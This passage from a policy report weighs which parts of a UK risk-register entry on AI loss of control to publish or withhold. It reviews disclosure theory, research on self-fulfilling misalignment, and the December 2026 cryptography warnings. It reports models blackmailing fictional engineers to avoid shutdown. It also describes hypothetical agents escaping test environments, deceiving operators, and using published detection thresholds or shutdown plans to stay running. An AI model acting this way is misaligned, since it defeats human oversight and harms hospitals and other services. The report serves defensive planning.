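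RAND picked datasets that looked sensitive, so the share of useful ones among all federal data was presumably even lower. But the researchers based their ratings on judgement, and they could not rule out that an attacker might combine several pieces of information that looked harmless. They also found no accepted way to measure the value of public access, which makes the last of the three questions the hardest to answer.

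RAND's distinction between choosing a target and planning an attack is probably more useful for a risk register than the percentages. RAND found that information for choosing a target was abundant, while current details about a site's layout, weaknesses and security were scarce. The researchers made an exception for weak points that are not obvious, such as a choke point in a power grid. By this reasoning, officials would tell attackers almost nothing new by writing that hospitals depend on computers, but could help them a lot by naming one little-known supplier whose failure would stop half of the hospitals working.

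However, the test barely addresses how defenders might use the information. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004), a law professor, considered two slogans that cannot both be right everywhere. Computer security experts say there is "no security through obscurity", because outsiders who can inspect a system will find its faults, while military experts say that "loose lips sink ships". Swire reconciled them by asking separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

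| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: disclosure makes little difference | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: weigh both effects |

Swire's model also explains why the answer differs between fields. Secrecy works best against a first attack, as with a hidden trap around a military base. It works poorly when attackers can easily try many times, as with a firewall, because they learn from each attempt. Disclosure helps defenders most when many of them are outside the organisation, it cannot inform only them, and no chain of command can make them improve their defences. Hospitals, banks, water companies and their suppliers fit that description much better than an army does.

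Officials can use the model to identify what to estimate, but it includes no easy way to estimate it. In a discussion on security specialist Adam Shostack's website, Swire agreed that it is often hard to know how much attackers learn.

Researchers have measured some effects of disclosing software flaws. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began sooner and reached more of the possible targets, but the total number of attacks was about the same. The authors wrote on an LSE blog that these attacks also ended sooner, which they took as a sign that defenders had put countermeasures in place faster.

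The case for openness in computer security may not apply to AI. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that AI researchers had borrowed their views on openness from computer security without checking that the conditions were the same. They proposed considering whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they could apply it, and whether an adequate defence exists. A software company can usually fix a flaw by sending its customers a patch. Many harmful uses of AI have no equivalent fix. For example, no patch can stop people from believing a convincing fake video.

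Publishing a loss-of-control scenario could help attackers or defenders, depending on what it describes. Developers still cannot reliably make a model act as they intend. If officials described an unsolved weakness in how companies monitor their agents, an attacker could use it at once, while defenders might wait years for a remedy. But a hospital that reads about a two-week outage can start training its staff to work on paper without waiting for a scientific advance.

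### What each part of an entry would give away

British officials already publish scenarios about human attackers, who could read them. Infosecurity Magazine describes the water entry in the 2026 register, in which an attacker gets into a water company's control systems and installs destructive software, leaving the company unable to monitor or control its equipment. Recovery could take several months. The policing entry lists reduced access to intelligence and possible damage to prosecutions among the effects. Officials evidently thought these outlines would help planners more than attackers.

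A loss-of-control entry written in the same way should be less useful to an attacker, because a loss of control may not involve an attacker. If an agent with an ordinary goal escaped from a company's test environment by accident, the escape would not have depended on anyone reading the register.

Someone could still release an agent on purpose, or weaken its safeguards and let it run. An uncontrollable agent would be a poor tool for extortion, because the gang has to be able to stop the attack when the victim pays. It would also be a poor tool for a state that wants to hurt one country and spare its allies. The lack of control would matter less to a group that only wants to destroy things. Hostile states or criminals could also exploit an accidental incident, for example by attacking a bank while its engineers were busy with a runaway agent.

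The table applies the tests of RAND, Swire, and Shevlane and Dafoe to five parts of a possible entry. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Part of the entry | Help to an attacker | Already public? | Help to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the risk | Very little | Yes, in speeches by the Prime Minister and the head of MI5 | Some, by putting it on planners' lists |
| Outline of the consequences | Little | Partly, since they resemble those of a cyber attack | A lot, for anyone who runs a service |
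| Causes | Little if general, a lot if step by step | In general terms | Some for service operators, more for developers |
| Detection thresholds | A lot | Probably not | A lot, but only for the people who monitor agents |
| Gaps in the response | Little if legal or general, a lot if tied to a site | In general terms | Some, mainly through pressure to close them |

The existence of the risk fits Swire's public-domain case. After so many official warnings, one more would create a very small attention hazard, though a register could bring the idea to people who don't follow speeches about AI. The outline of the consequences is closest to his open-source case, because thousands of organisations could use it, officials cannot identify them all in advance, and the Cabinet Office has no authority over most of them.

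Describing causes requires more care. A general statement that some of the summer's test environments were set up wrongly gives other companies reason to check their own settings, but publishing the specific mistake in one company's system before the company has fixed it would help an attacker find the weakness.

A detection threshold is the level of unusual behaviour that triggers an alarm, such as a number of new accounts or an amount of data leaving a network. Anyone who knew the threshold could try to stay just below it, and a hospital manager who doesn't run the monitoring would gain nothing from knowing it. Thresholds are therefore the clearest example of Swire's military case, unless the aim of publishing them is to let outside specialists check them.

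Gaps in the response are the hardest to judge, because publishing them can both help an attacker and embarrass a government into acting. Anyone can look up some gaps, such as the lack of a legal power to halt a model's deployment, but a list of the hospitals that cannot disconnect their AI suppliers would be useful to an attacker and hard to find elsewhere. RAND's warning about combining harmless pieces of information also applies. A recovery time in the national register, a supplier's name in a local one and a contract on a council website might together reveal more than any official intended.

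### Whether text about misaligned AI makes models misbehave

A published loss-of-control scenario might influence the AI systems it warns about, because language models learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, including text about AI. No earlier risk register had to allow for this possibility, since what the Cabinet Office writes about floods, for example, does not affect how floods behave.

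Some AI researchers now suspect that models pick up expectations about how an AI system behaves from stories and warnings in which AI systems deceive people or resist being switched off, and then act accordingly. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. It fits a category that Bostrom described with people in mind, the "template hazard", in which someone copies a bad role model without meaning to.

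Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, carried out the first controlled test by training models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of terms to filter out most text about AI, along with stories about hostile machines. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial news articles, research papers, film plots and other documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. These documents made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

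The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model was designing its own successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The artificial documents had described situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, which were drawn from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, as a share of its answers.

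| What the model read | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected these models, and removing it helped. But adding billions of tokens about badly behaved AI raised the misaligned share by only six percentage points on the matching scenarios and made no difference on the others. A model choosing at random between the two options would also score about 50%, so the 51% result does not show a settled tendency to misbehave and may mean that the model had little preference either way.

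Before releasing models, companies put them through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and avoid harm. After Tice and colleagues did this with their models, the version trained on text about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train out later. However, some versions given the bad examples only late in training remained worse after post-training. The benefit of good examples lasted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the version trained on ordinary text.

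These experiments have clear limits, most of which Tice and colleagues acknowledge. The models chose between two written options, which is much simpler than working for hours with real tools. The models were small, their post-training left out some methods that leading companies use, and the researchers could not afford to repeat each training run to see how much results varied by chance.

The nearest thing to a replication is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, which tested the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. Researchers gave one copy of the model 230,000 documents about badly behaved AI, gave another the same number about well-behaved AI, and gave a third neither set. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but left out safety training because it might have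 hidden the effect.

On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found and tended to shrink with the reasoning training. In more realistic conversations, the two models trained on extra documents mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks in which the models acted as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI noted that training on documents about bad behaviour sometimes produced a better-behaved model, perhaps because it made the problem easier to recognise. This is weak reassurance, since the models may instead have become better at detecting tests. The researchers also used only about 340 million tokens of the documents, compared with more than five billion in the earlier study, so more documents might have had a larger effect.

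Anthropic has blamed online text for a real model's behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe earlier tests in which models from several companies blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company now attributes this mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Silicon Canals reports in more detail that the researchers compared several explanations and favoured one in which gaps in safety training let habits from earlier training re-emerge. On this account, the text supplied the habit, but better safety training would have suppressed it. Anthropic was explaining a model it had already trained, which is weaker evidence about causes than training several models on different text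 would be.

### One document among billions

Even if the effect is real, a single register entry would make up a tiny part of a model's training data. A 1,000-word entry would be roughly 1,300 tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens on badly behaved AI to get their six-point rise, around four million times as many. If newspapers, councils and bloggers published 10,000 pieces of the same length about the entry, the total would still be less than 1/400 of the 5.5 billion.

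Plenty of such text is also online already. The filter in the experiment flagged 9.3% of the main training data, or more than 46 billion tokens. Much of that was probably harmless, because the filter caught general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines. The flagged text included science fiction, safety research and news reports, which governments could not withdraw.

The comparison assumes that influence grows roughly with volume, which may be wrong. Tice and colleagues list as an open question whether a fixed amount of text could be enough to influence a model, however much other text it is trained on. Developers may also give official documents extra weight because they are well written and reliable. However, the artificial documents showed an AI system choosing to misbehave and explained why, thousands of times for each test question. A paragraph about how long a hospital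 might be without its computers contains hardly any of that. An entry written from the AI agent's point of view, with its reasons for deceiving people, would be closer to the harmful material without being more useful to the hospital.

Whatever governments publish, developers can filter the text before training, as Tice and colleagues did. Leaving out one official web page would be easy, but copies in news stories would be harder to find. Filtering on a large scale also leaves the model knowing less about the subject. In an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the researchers said that they did not expect to recommend such filtering, since models would become much worse at reasoning about AI. That could be a serious drawback for a company that wants its models to help with safety research, or for a government that wants to ask one about loss of control.

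Adding good examples worked better in the experiment. Many of the documents described an AI system that considered a harmful action and decided against it, so the model learned about the danger and the preferred response together. Also filtering out the bad material brought no clear further improvement. Adding the examples near the end of the main training kept most of the benefit, although average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points. OpenAI's results are also a reason for caution, because its version of the remedy did not carry over to realistic tasks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Anthropic's solution was to teach its model the reasons for good behaviour as well as the rules.

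Together, the experiments give the government little reason to keep a short, factual scenario out of the register for fear that training on it would make future models behave badly. They are a stronger reason for developers to pay attention to their training data.

### An AI system that reads the response plan

A plan for stopping an AI system raises a different problem, because the system could use the plan to avoid being stopped, even if the text had not changed its behaviour. An agent that treats being switched off as an obstacle to its task might look up information about shutdown, just as it would look up an error message. It might remember the plan from its training or find it on the web during the incident. Finding it online is plausible, because some of the summer's agents reached the real internet.

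A model's general habits may depend on millions of documents, but it can use a fact from a published scenario after reading it once, so the volume of other text offers no protection. Filtering the scenario out of the training data also helps less, because an agent can still find it with a search engine.

Whether a published plan would help an agent stay running depends on which facts it contains. The number of days a water company should plan for, or where a council would hand out bottled water, would not help. Details that might help include detection thresholds, the order in which responders would disconnect systems, and the channels they would use to talk to one another. Tice and colleagues generally prefer adding good examples to removing bad ones, but they make an exception for text of this sort. They warn that detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning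 could help the model work out when someone is watching.

Swire's distinction between first and repeated attacks helps to show where secrecy would be worthwhile. A company's everyday monitoring covers huge numbers of tasks, and a model may learn during training which behaviour gets caught. Keeping the details secret would then help only for a limited time, so developers need monitoring that works even if the model knows about it. A national emergency plan is more like a hidden trap around a military base, because responders might use it once in a decade, and an AI agent that had never encountered it would have had no chance to learn from earlier attempts.

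Keeping the plan off the public web would not be enough to stop AI systems from reading it. If a hospital lets an AI agent search its internal files, the agent can read any emergency plan stored there. The same applies to a government department that uses AI to summarise its documents. Officials who restrict a plan to named readers would need to decide whether any AI system may read it, and they might want to keep the most sensitive pages only on paper.

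So far this argument rests mostly on how the systems work, and nobody knows how much an agent would gain from such a plan in practice. Secrecy also slows down the people who have to use the plan. A new night manager who has never seen the procedure may lose an hour finding somebody who has. Where possible, responders should therefore choose measures that still work when the agent knows about them, such as unplugging a network cable in a locked room.

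## Ways to publish part of an assessment

Suppose a company abroad is testing AI agents, and some of them start running on computers they have no permission to use. The agents spread across several countries, including Britain, and hospitals, banks and councils lose some services for days. British officials who assess such an incident in advance can tell the public almost everything in the assessment, tell them nothing, or show different parts to different readers.

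### From silence to a full account

The least open choice is to leave the incident out. Britain did this with every national emergency until 2008, when it published its first National Risk Register, and it still leaves out some sensitive risks. Leaving an incident out has few drawbacks at first and gives attackers no information. But only officials and the people they brief can prepare, and if the assessment leaks, the public first hears about the danger from the leak.

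A government can instead acknowledge that it has assessed the risk without describing it. British ministers have done this with the loss-of-control scenarios in the AI Risk Register, as officials did with end-to-end encryption in the Chronic Risks Analysis. MPs and journalists then know what to ask for, but a hospital manager learns almost nothing. The main drawback is speculation, which can be damaging.

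A chronic-risk description would explain that AI agents are becoming more capable and that hospitals rely on them more each year. This would help a hospital decide whether to keep staff who can book appointments by hand. Officials would not have to defend a likelihood score, but nobody could use the description to test a plan for a five-day outage. Britain has chronic-risk descriptions for antimicrobial resistance and AI, but the one for AI does not cover loss of control.

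For that, planners need an acute scenario that gives the length of the outage and a range for its likelihood, as Britain did for a large digital outage in 2026. Thousands of organisations could then plan for the same emergency. Officials would have to defend and update the range, and some newspapers would quote only the higher figure.

The most open option is to publish the full scenario, including the gaps in the response. The government might disclose that no minister could order the company to stop its agents, or that some hospitals had no manual backup. Parliament would learn the most from this option, but so would attackers if the published details identified particular sites.

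Governments rarely volunteer an account of the gaps in their emergency plans. In October 2016, British officials rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with one. The government kept the report private. The Guardian published a leaked copy in May 2020, and the government released the report that October, after Covid-19 had tested the plans. Security was a weak reason for the delay, because disclosing a shortage of social care would not help a virus spread. Secrecy about some gaps is easier to justify for loss of control, because an AI agent could read about weaknesses in the plans for stopping it and exploit them.

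### Restricted readers, delays and outside checks

British emergency responders already share restricted documents through ResilienceDirect, a secure government website. Officials could use it to tell a Local Resilience Forum which hospitals in its area depend on the same AI supplier. They could also borrow the Traffic Light Protocol, which cyber security teams use to label information. Information marked red is for named individuals, amber is for an organisation and sometimes its clients, green is for a wider professional community, and clear is for anyone. Officials could label each paragraph of an assessment separately, so that one sensitive sentence did not keep the whole document private. However, restricted versions become harder to keep secret as more people read them, and many people would have to respond to a national emergency.

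A parliamentary committee can read more because it is much smaller. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, questions the intelligence agencies in private and publishes reports with asterisks in place of secret passages. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the Prime Minister can remove material that would harm the agencies' work after consulting the committee, which must then state that something is missing. Members could ask whether officials were fixing weaknesses that the public register left out, although they could not tell a hospital about them. The Prime Minister also has some control over timing. The committee sent its Russia report to Downing Street in October 2019, but it did not come out until July 2020, well after a general election. The committee's work centres on intelligence, so ministers might have to widen its remit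 to cover the AI Security Institute.

Delayed release suits information that becomes less dangerous with time. If the agents escaped because of a faulty setting, knowing about it helps an attacker only until companies correct it. But a delay needs a release date, preferably one that somebody outside the department can enforce. In February 2024 a minister said the government was committed to publishing the AI Risk Register, but he gave no date, and none of it appears to have come out since.

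Independent reviewers can check material that is withheld from the public. When GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovers a software flaw, it must decide whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Its published process favours telling the manufacturer by default, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees that process. The public doesn't see the flaws that GCHQ keeps secret, but it knows that someone outside the agency can examine the decisions.

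The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, often publishes a shortened version of a sensitive report and explains near the beginning what kind of information it has removed. British officials could describe each omission in a loss-of-control entry and let a security-cleared reviewer check the description.

### How researchers disclose software flaws

Security researchers have decades of practice at publishing part of what they know. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately reports a software flaw to the company that makes the product. The company prepares a fix, and the details are published on an agreed date or when a deadline expires. Without a deadline, the company might leave the flaw unfixed for years.

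Project Zero, a Google team that searches for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the company releases a fix in that time, the team publishes 30 days after the fix, so that customers can install it first. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline falls to seven days. In July 2025 the team also began announcing, about a week after each report, which company and product were involved and when the deadline would expire. Customers learn early that a fix is coming, but the announcement contains no technical details.

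Announcing that a flaw exists can prompt others to work out the details, even if none are published. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that converts website names into numerical addresses. Software companies prepared fixes in secret and released them together on 8 July, when the flaw was announced. Kaminsky planned to explain it at a conference in August, but another specialist publicly guessed how it worked, and on 21 July a security company accidentally confirmed the guess. Careful organisations had time to install the fix in those 13 days, but slower ones were left exposed.

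This model would work well for some causes of the invented incident. If the agents had escaped through a flaw in widely used testing software, officials could tell its maker privately, set a deadline and publish the flaw once customers had corrected it.

A 90-day deadline for publishing the cause of an outage would work badly if the cause were that developers cannot reliably make their models obey, because no company can fix that in 90 days. Publishing at the deadline might put people at risk before a remedy existed, while waiting for a remedy could delay publication indefinitely. Officials could still publish the expected length of the outage immediately and set a date to reconsider whether to keep the cause secret.

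### California's frontier AI law

Under California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, some information about advanced AI goes to the public and some goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response. The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that develop models with very large amounts of computing power. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, review the framework every year and release a report with each new model.

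The companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cyber security, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. A British register could adopt the same rule. Readers would learn much more from a note such as "detection thresholds, removed because an AI agent could use them to avoid detection" than from a document shortened without explanation.

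The state receives more information than the public does. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's public records law does not apply to these reports, but from 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that leaves out the companies' names.

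As Stix and colleagues note, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only when it causes death or bodily injury. Other parts of the definition cover catastrophic harm and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The invented incident would probably qualify if patients were harmed or the damage exceeded $1 billion. A smaller escape that only blocked hospital bookings for an afternoon might not qualify, although a planner could learn a lot from it.

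The law requires no routine independent check of the redactions, but the state's attorney general could presumably compare the redacted and unredacted versions in a lawsuit. Protecting trade secrets would also be a weaker reason to redact a government's register than a company's own report. A department that gave this reason would need to show that the information was a company's trade secret and not just embarrassing to the department.

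### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

In December 2026 the US government and two AI companies tried to warn people about a danger without explaining it. The danger was to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. This was not a case of loss of control, but the officials involved faced a similar choice about how much to publish.

On 2 December the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They named no algorithm and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA issued a separate notice the same day, urging the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. In that notice,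 the agency called the discoveries a "significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

That evening Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote online that Cloudflare had received a briefing, that the matter was "a big deal" and that he could not give all the details yet. When asked what the discoveries affected, he told people to assume that they affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main methods for securing websites. Someone asked whether a standard form of RSA had been broken, and he replied that there were worse things, but later deleted the reply. By about 2 a.m. he had written that "we're not doomed".

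Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves to authorise payments. Torpey (2026) reported in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* that Bitcoin's price fell by as much as 14%, from about $59,300 shortly after Prince's posts to about $50,900 the next morning, and that cryptocurrencies as a whole lost roughly $200 billion in 24 hours.

Specialists tried to work out what the government had left out. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which methods the NSA wanted operators to remove and suggested that the problem lay in a common type of elliptic curve. Critics pointed out that the NSA had dropped one of those curves from its approved list years earlier, so the clue might mean nothing. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI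 had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Two OpenAI researchers even had to deny an investor's claim that the company had enabled ordinary computers to match quantum ones on the relevant mathematics, according to *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement on 5 December. Anthropic (2026) explained that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new quantum-resistant standards. Both companies would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The companies withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries.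 They had consulted the US government "on what to disclose and when".

The companies had good reason to withhold the methods, because an organisation can need years to replace its cryptography, and anyone who learned the methods could use them at once. Less was at stake in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other attacks in detail. Neither affected systems in everyday use.

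### What the market reaction shows

Most of the fall in bitcoin came before the joint statement, so the fall is poor evidence that the statement frightened investors. The price dropped to about $41,000 on Saturday 5 December, the day the companies published the statement. According to The Rupture Brief, the price rose slightly after publication but had lost that gain by mid-afternoon. Ivanov (2026) reported in *Bitcoin rebounds 8.6% to $47,700, still down 21% on the week* that bitcoin had recovered to about $47,700 by early Monday, still 21% lower than a week before. That implies a price of about $60,600 a week earlier, so bitcoin had regained about a third of what it lost.

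The warnings were only one of the causes. Bitcoin had been falling since September, and many traders had borrowed to invest, which forced them to sell as prices dropped. On the day of the first crash, the owners of four wallets untouched since about 2010 also moved their coins. Investors may have acted reasonably, because a break in elliptic-curve cryptography could make some of their coins easy to steal. A hospital's outage plan contains no comparable information about the value of an asset, so the same wording in a risk register would probably not cause a crash.

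The episode is better evidence about how people fill gaps in a warning. In *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, Sabin (2026) argues that executives and influencers offered alarming interpretations because the companies had published no details. Readers knew that something was wrong but not which systems it affected. Officials could hardly name the algorithm without showing attackers where to look, and by December 2026 attackers might have had AI systems that could do much of the searching. But officials could have explained much sooner that the discoveries left the new standards intact. The companies' explanation, three days after the first warnings, was short and disclosed little sensitive detail.

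Prince's posts show that restricted briefings can cause more alarm than either silence or a full explanation when the people briefed are allowed to say that a secret is serious but not what it is. If British officials privately briefed hospitals and cloud companies about runaway agents, they would need to publish a plain summary on the same day and agree with those companies on what they could repeat.

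Vague warnings can also push people into the wrong precautions. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) warns that a rushed change of cryptography will cost more than a planned one and may disable important systems. Similarly, a hospital told only that AI agents might escape could disconnect all its AI tools, including harmless ones. Sabin worries about the opposite mistake, that after several scares fewer people will believe a fully justified warning.

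### A sample entry

The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 is a partial precedent for the incident at the start of this section. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent that hack. The entry below describes a hypothetical incident that is wider and longer than the hack. All its figures are invented to show the format and are not estimates.

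> **INVENTED EXAMPLE: Unauthorised AI agents disrupt services in several countries.** Without anyone intending it, AI agents leave a company's test environment overseas and run without permission on cloud computers in five countries, including the UK. Hospitals, banks and councils lose booking, payment and record systems. The **likelihood** is 1–25% within five years, and confidence in this range is low. The **impact** is moderate. Services are unavailable for three to seven days, hospitals cancel routine appointments, and some patients come to harm. The **assumptions** are that the agents run for two days before anyone notices, electricity and telephone networks keep working, and engineers can eventually remove every agent. The **warning signs** are accounts that nobody remembers creating, unexplained cloud computing bills, and agents that continue after staff have told them to stop. The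 Cabinet Office leads the **response**, but no minister can order the developer to shut down its agents. Every organisation should know who can disconnect an AI supplier at night, and should be able to work by hand for seven days. For **recovery**, most services return within a week, but engineers need up to six weeks to confirm that no agents remain.

Stix and colleagues would call this a bounded loss of control, because people can still contain it. A permanent loss of control would need a separate entry, since the instructions about working by hand for a week would not apply to it. The range uses the register's existing boundaries to avoid suggesting more precision than the evidence allows.

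The wording gives the likelihood next to its low confidence rating and describes the agents' effects rather than their reasoning. It also includes an awkward but already public fact about ministers' powers.

The full assessment would contain more than this. The table divides it into parts for the public, for named emergency planners and companies (restricted), and for officials with security clearance (classified), based on the tests of how much extra help a document gives attackers and defenders.

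| Field | Public | Restricted | Classified | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Outline of the incident | Corrected settings, until customers have installed them | Steps by which the agents could escape | Hospitals need the outline, but the steps could help someone cause an escape |
| Likelihood | Range and confidence rating | None | Intelligence behind the range | A range tells an attacker very little, but a source may be at risk |
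| Impact | Types of service and length of the outage | Suppliers that many organisations share | Sites whose failure would do the most damage | Planners need durations, but names would help someone choose a target |
| Assumptions | All those that affect the length or harm | Companies' confidential test results | None | Outside experts can correct only the assumptions they can read |
| Warning signs | Signs that ordinary staff could notice | Detection thresholds, for monitoring teams | Methods for detecting agents that hide | An agent or attacker could stay below a published threshold |
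| Response capability | Who leads, and which legal powers are missing | Contacts and the order for disconnecting systems | Unrepaired weaknesses at particular sites | Legal gaps are already public, but practical ones may be open to attack |
| Recovery | Expected times and manual alternatives | Order in which engineers restore services | None | Everyone needs the times, but the order shows which systems matter most |

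Restricting a supplier's name would inconvenience planners for little benefit if its customers already know that it serves half the hospitals in a region. Officials should check what information is already available before they restrict any of it.

The detection field is the part of the invented entry most likely to be wrong. Its figure of two days is a guess, and Somani and colleagues found that governments had no agreed way to recognise the early signs. Publishing the assumption would let specialists challenge it without seeing the thresholds.

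### Who should decide, and when to revise

The department that owns the risk knows the subject best, so it should propose which passages to withhold. It should not make the final decision, because it may also have missed the gaps. The AI Security Institute would be an obvious source of technical advice, but it had its own incident in 2026 and might prefer not to publish how long such incidents go unnoticed. AI companies should be able to correct errors and ask for time to fix a flaw, but they should not have a veto.

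The American warnings show why it matters who decides. Soghoian argues that NIST, the civilian standards agency, should speak for the US government on cryptography instead of the NSA, and that officials should brief academic cryptographers and let them talk. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks other people's codes, so it can benefit when a weakness stays secret. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has also stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed to get a "first look" at any later findings.

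In a workable arrangement for a British entry, the Cabinet Office would decide what to omit, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, and a security-cleared reviewer outside government would read the complete text. The reviewer could report to Parliament on whether each omission matched its stated reason. A minister could still overrule the reviewer, but would have to do so openly.

Officials should review the entry at least once a year and whenever something important changes. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) suggests warning levels that could trigger a review. At level 1, worrying behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests. At level 3, several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern, and at level 5, control mechanisms fail and harm is widespread. The behaviour to watch for includes deceiving operators, resisting shutdown and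 acquiring resources without permission.

These levels would need some adjustment. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were in a test, which suggests level 1, but they broke into a real company's systems, which suggests at least level 2. Officials could avoid this ambiguity by adding triggers taken from the entry itself. They would revise the entry if agents ran unnoticed for more than two days, an outage lasted longer than a week, or Parliament gave a minister the power to shut agents down. Each withheld passage should also have a review date, so that it doesn't stay secret just because it was forgotten.

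### Telling prudent redaction from concealment

Readers can't judge a passage they can't see, but they can check whether the reason for removing it makes sense. Removing a detection threshold is easy to justify, because an AI agent or an attacker could use it to avoid detection. Removing the fact that nobody has rehearsed a response is much harder to justify, unless it points to a particular site. If most of the removals would spare a minister embarrassment and few would hinder an attacker, readers have good reason to be suspicious.

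Readers can also compare what a government does with what it publishes. If officials told hospitals that the risk was remote while buying manual backup systems for their own departments, the public text would probably be misleading. A department can make concealment harder by marking each omission, giving a date for reconsidering it and letting an outsider read the original. A reviewer who sees only what the department provides could still miss something.

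Anthropic and OpenAI's statement does fairly well on these tests. The companies listed what they were withholding, and the methods are clearly dangerous. They are also hurrying to change systems themselves, which is consistent with their warning. The reason for keeping the exact dates of the discoveries secret is less clear. The dates might hint at how quickly the models work, but they would also let outsiders check the companies' claim that they told the government promptly. The companies set no date for releasing the rest and named no independent reviewer, so the public has to take that claim on trust.
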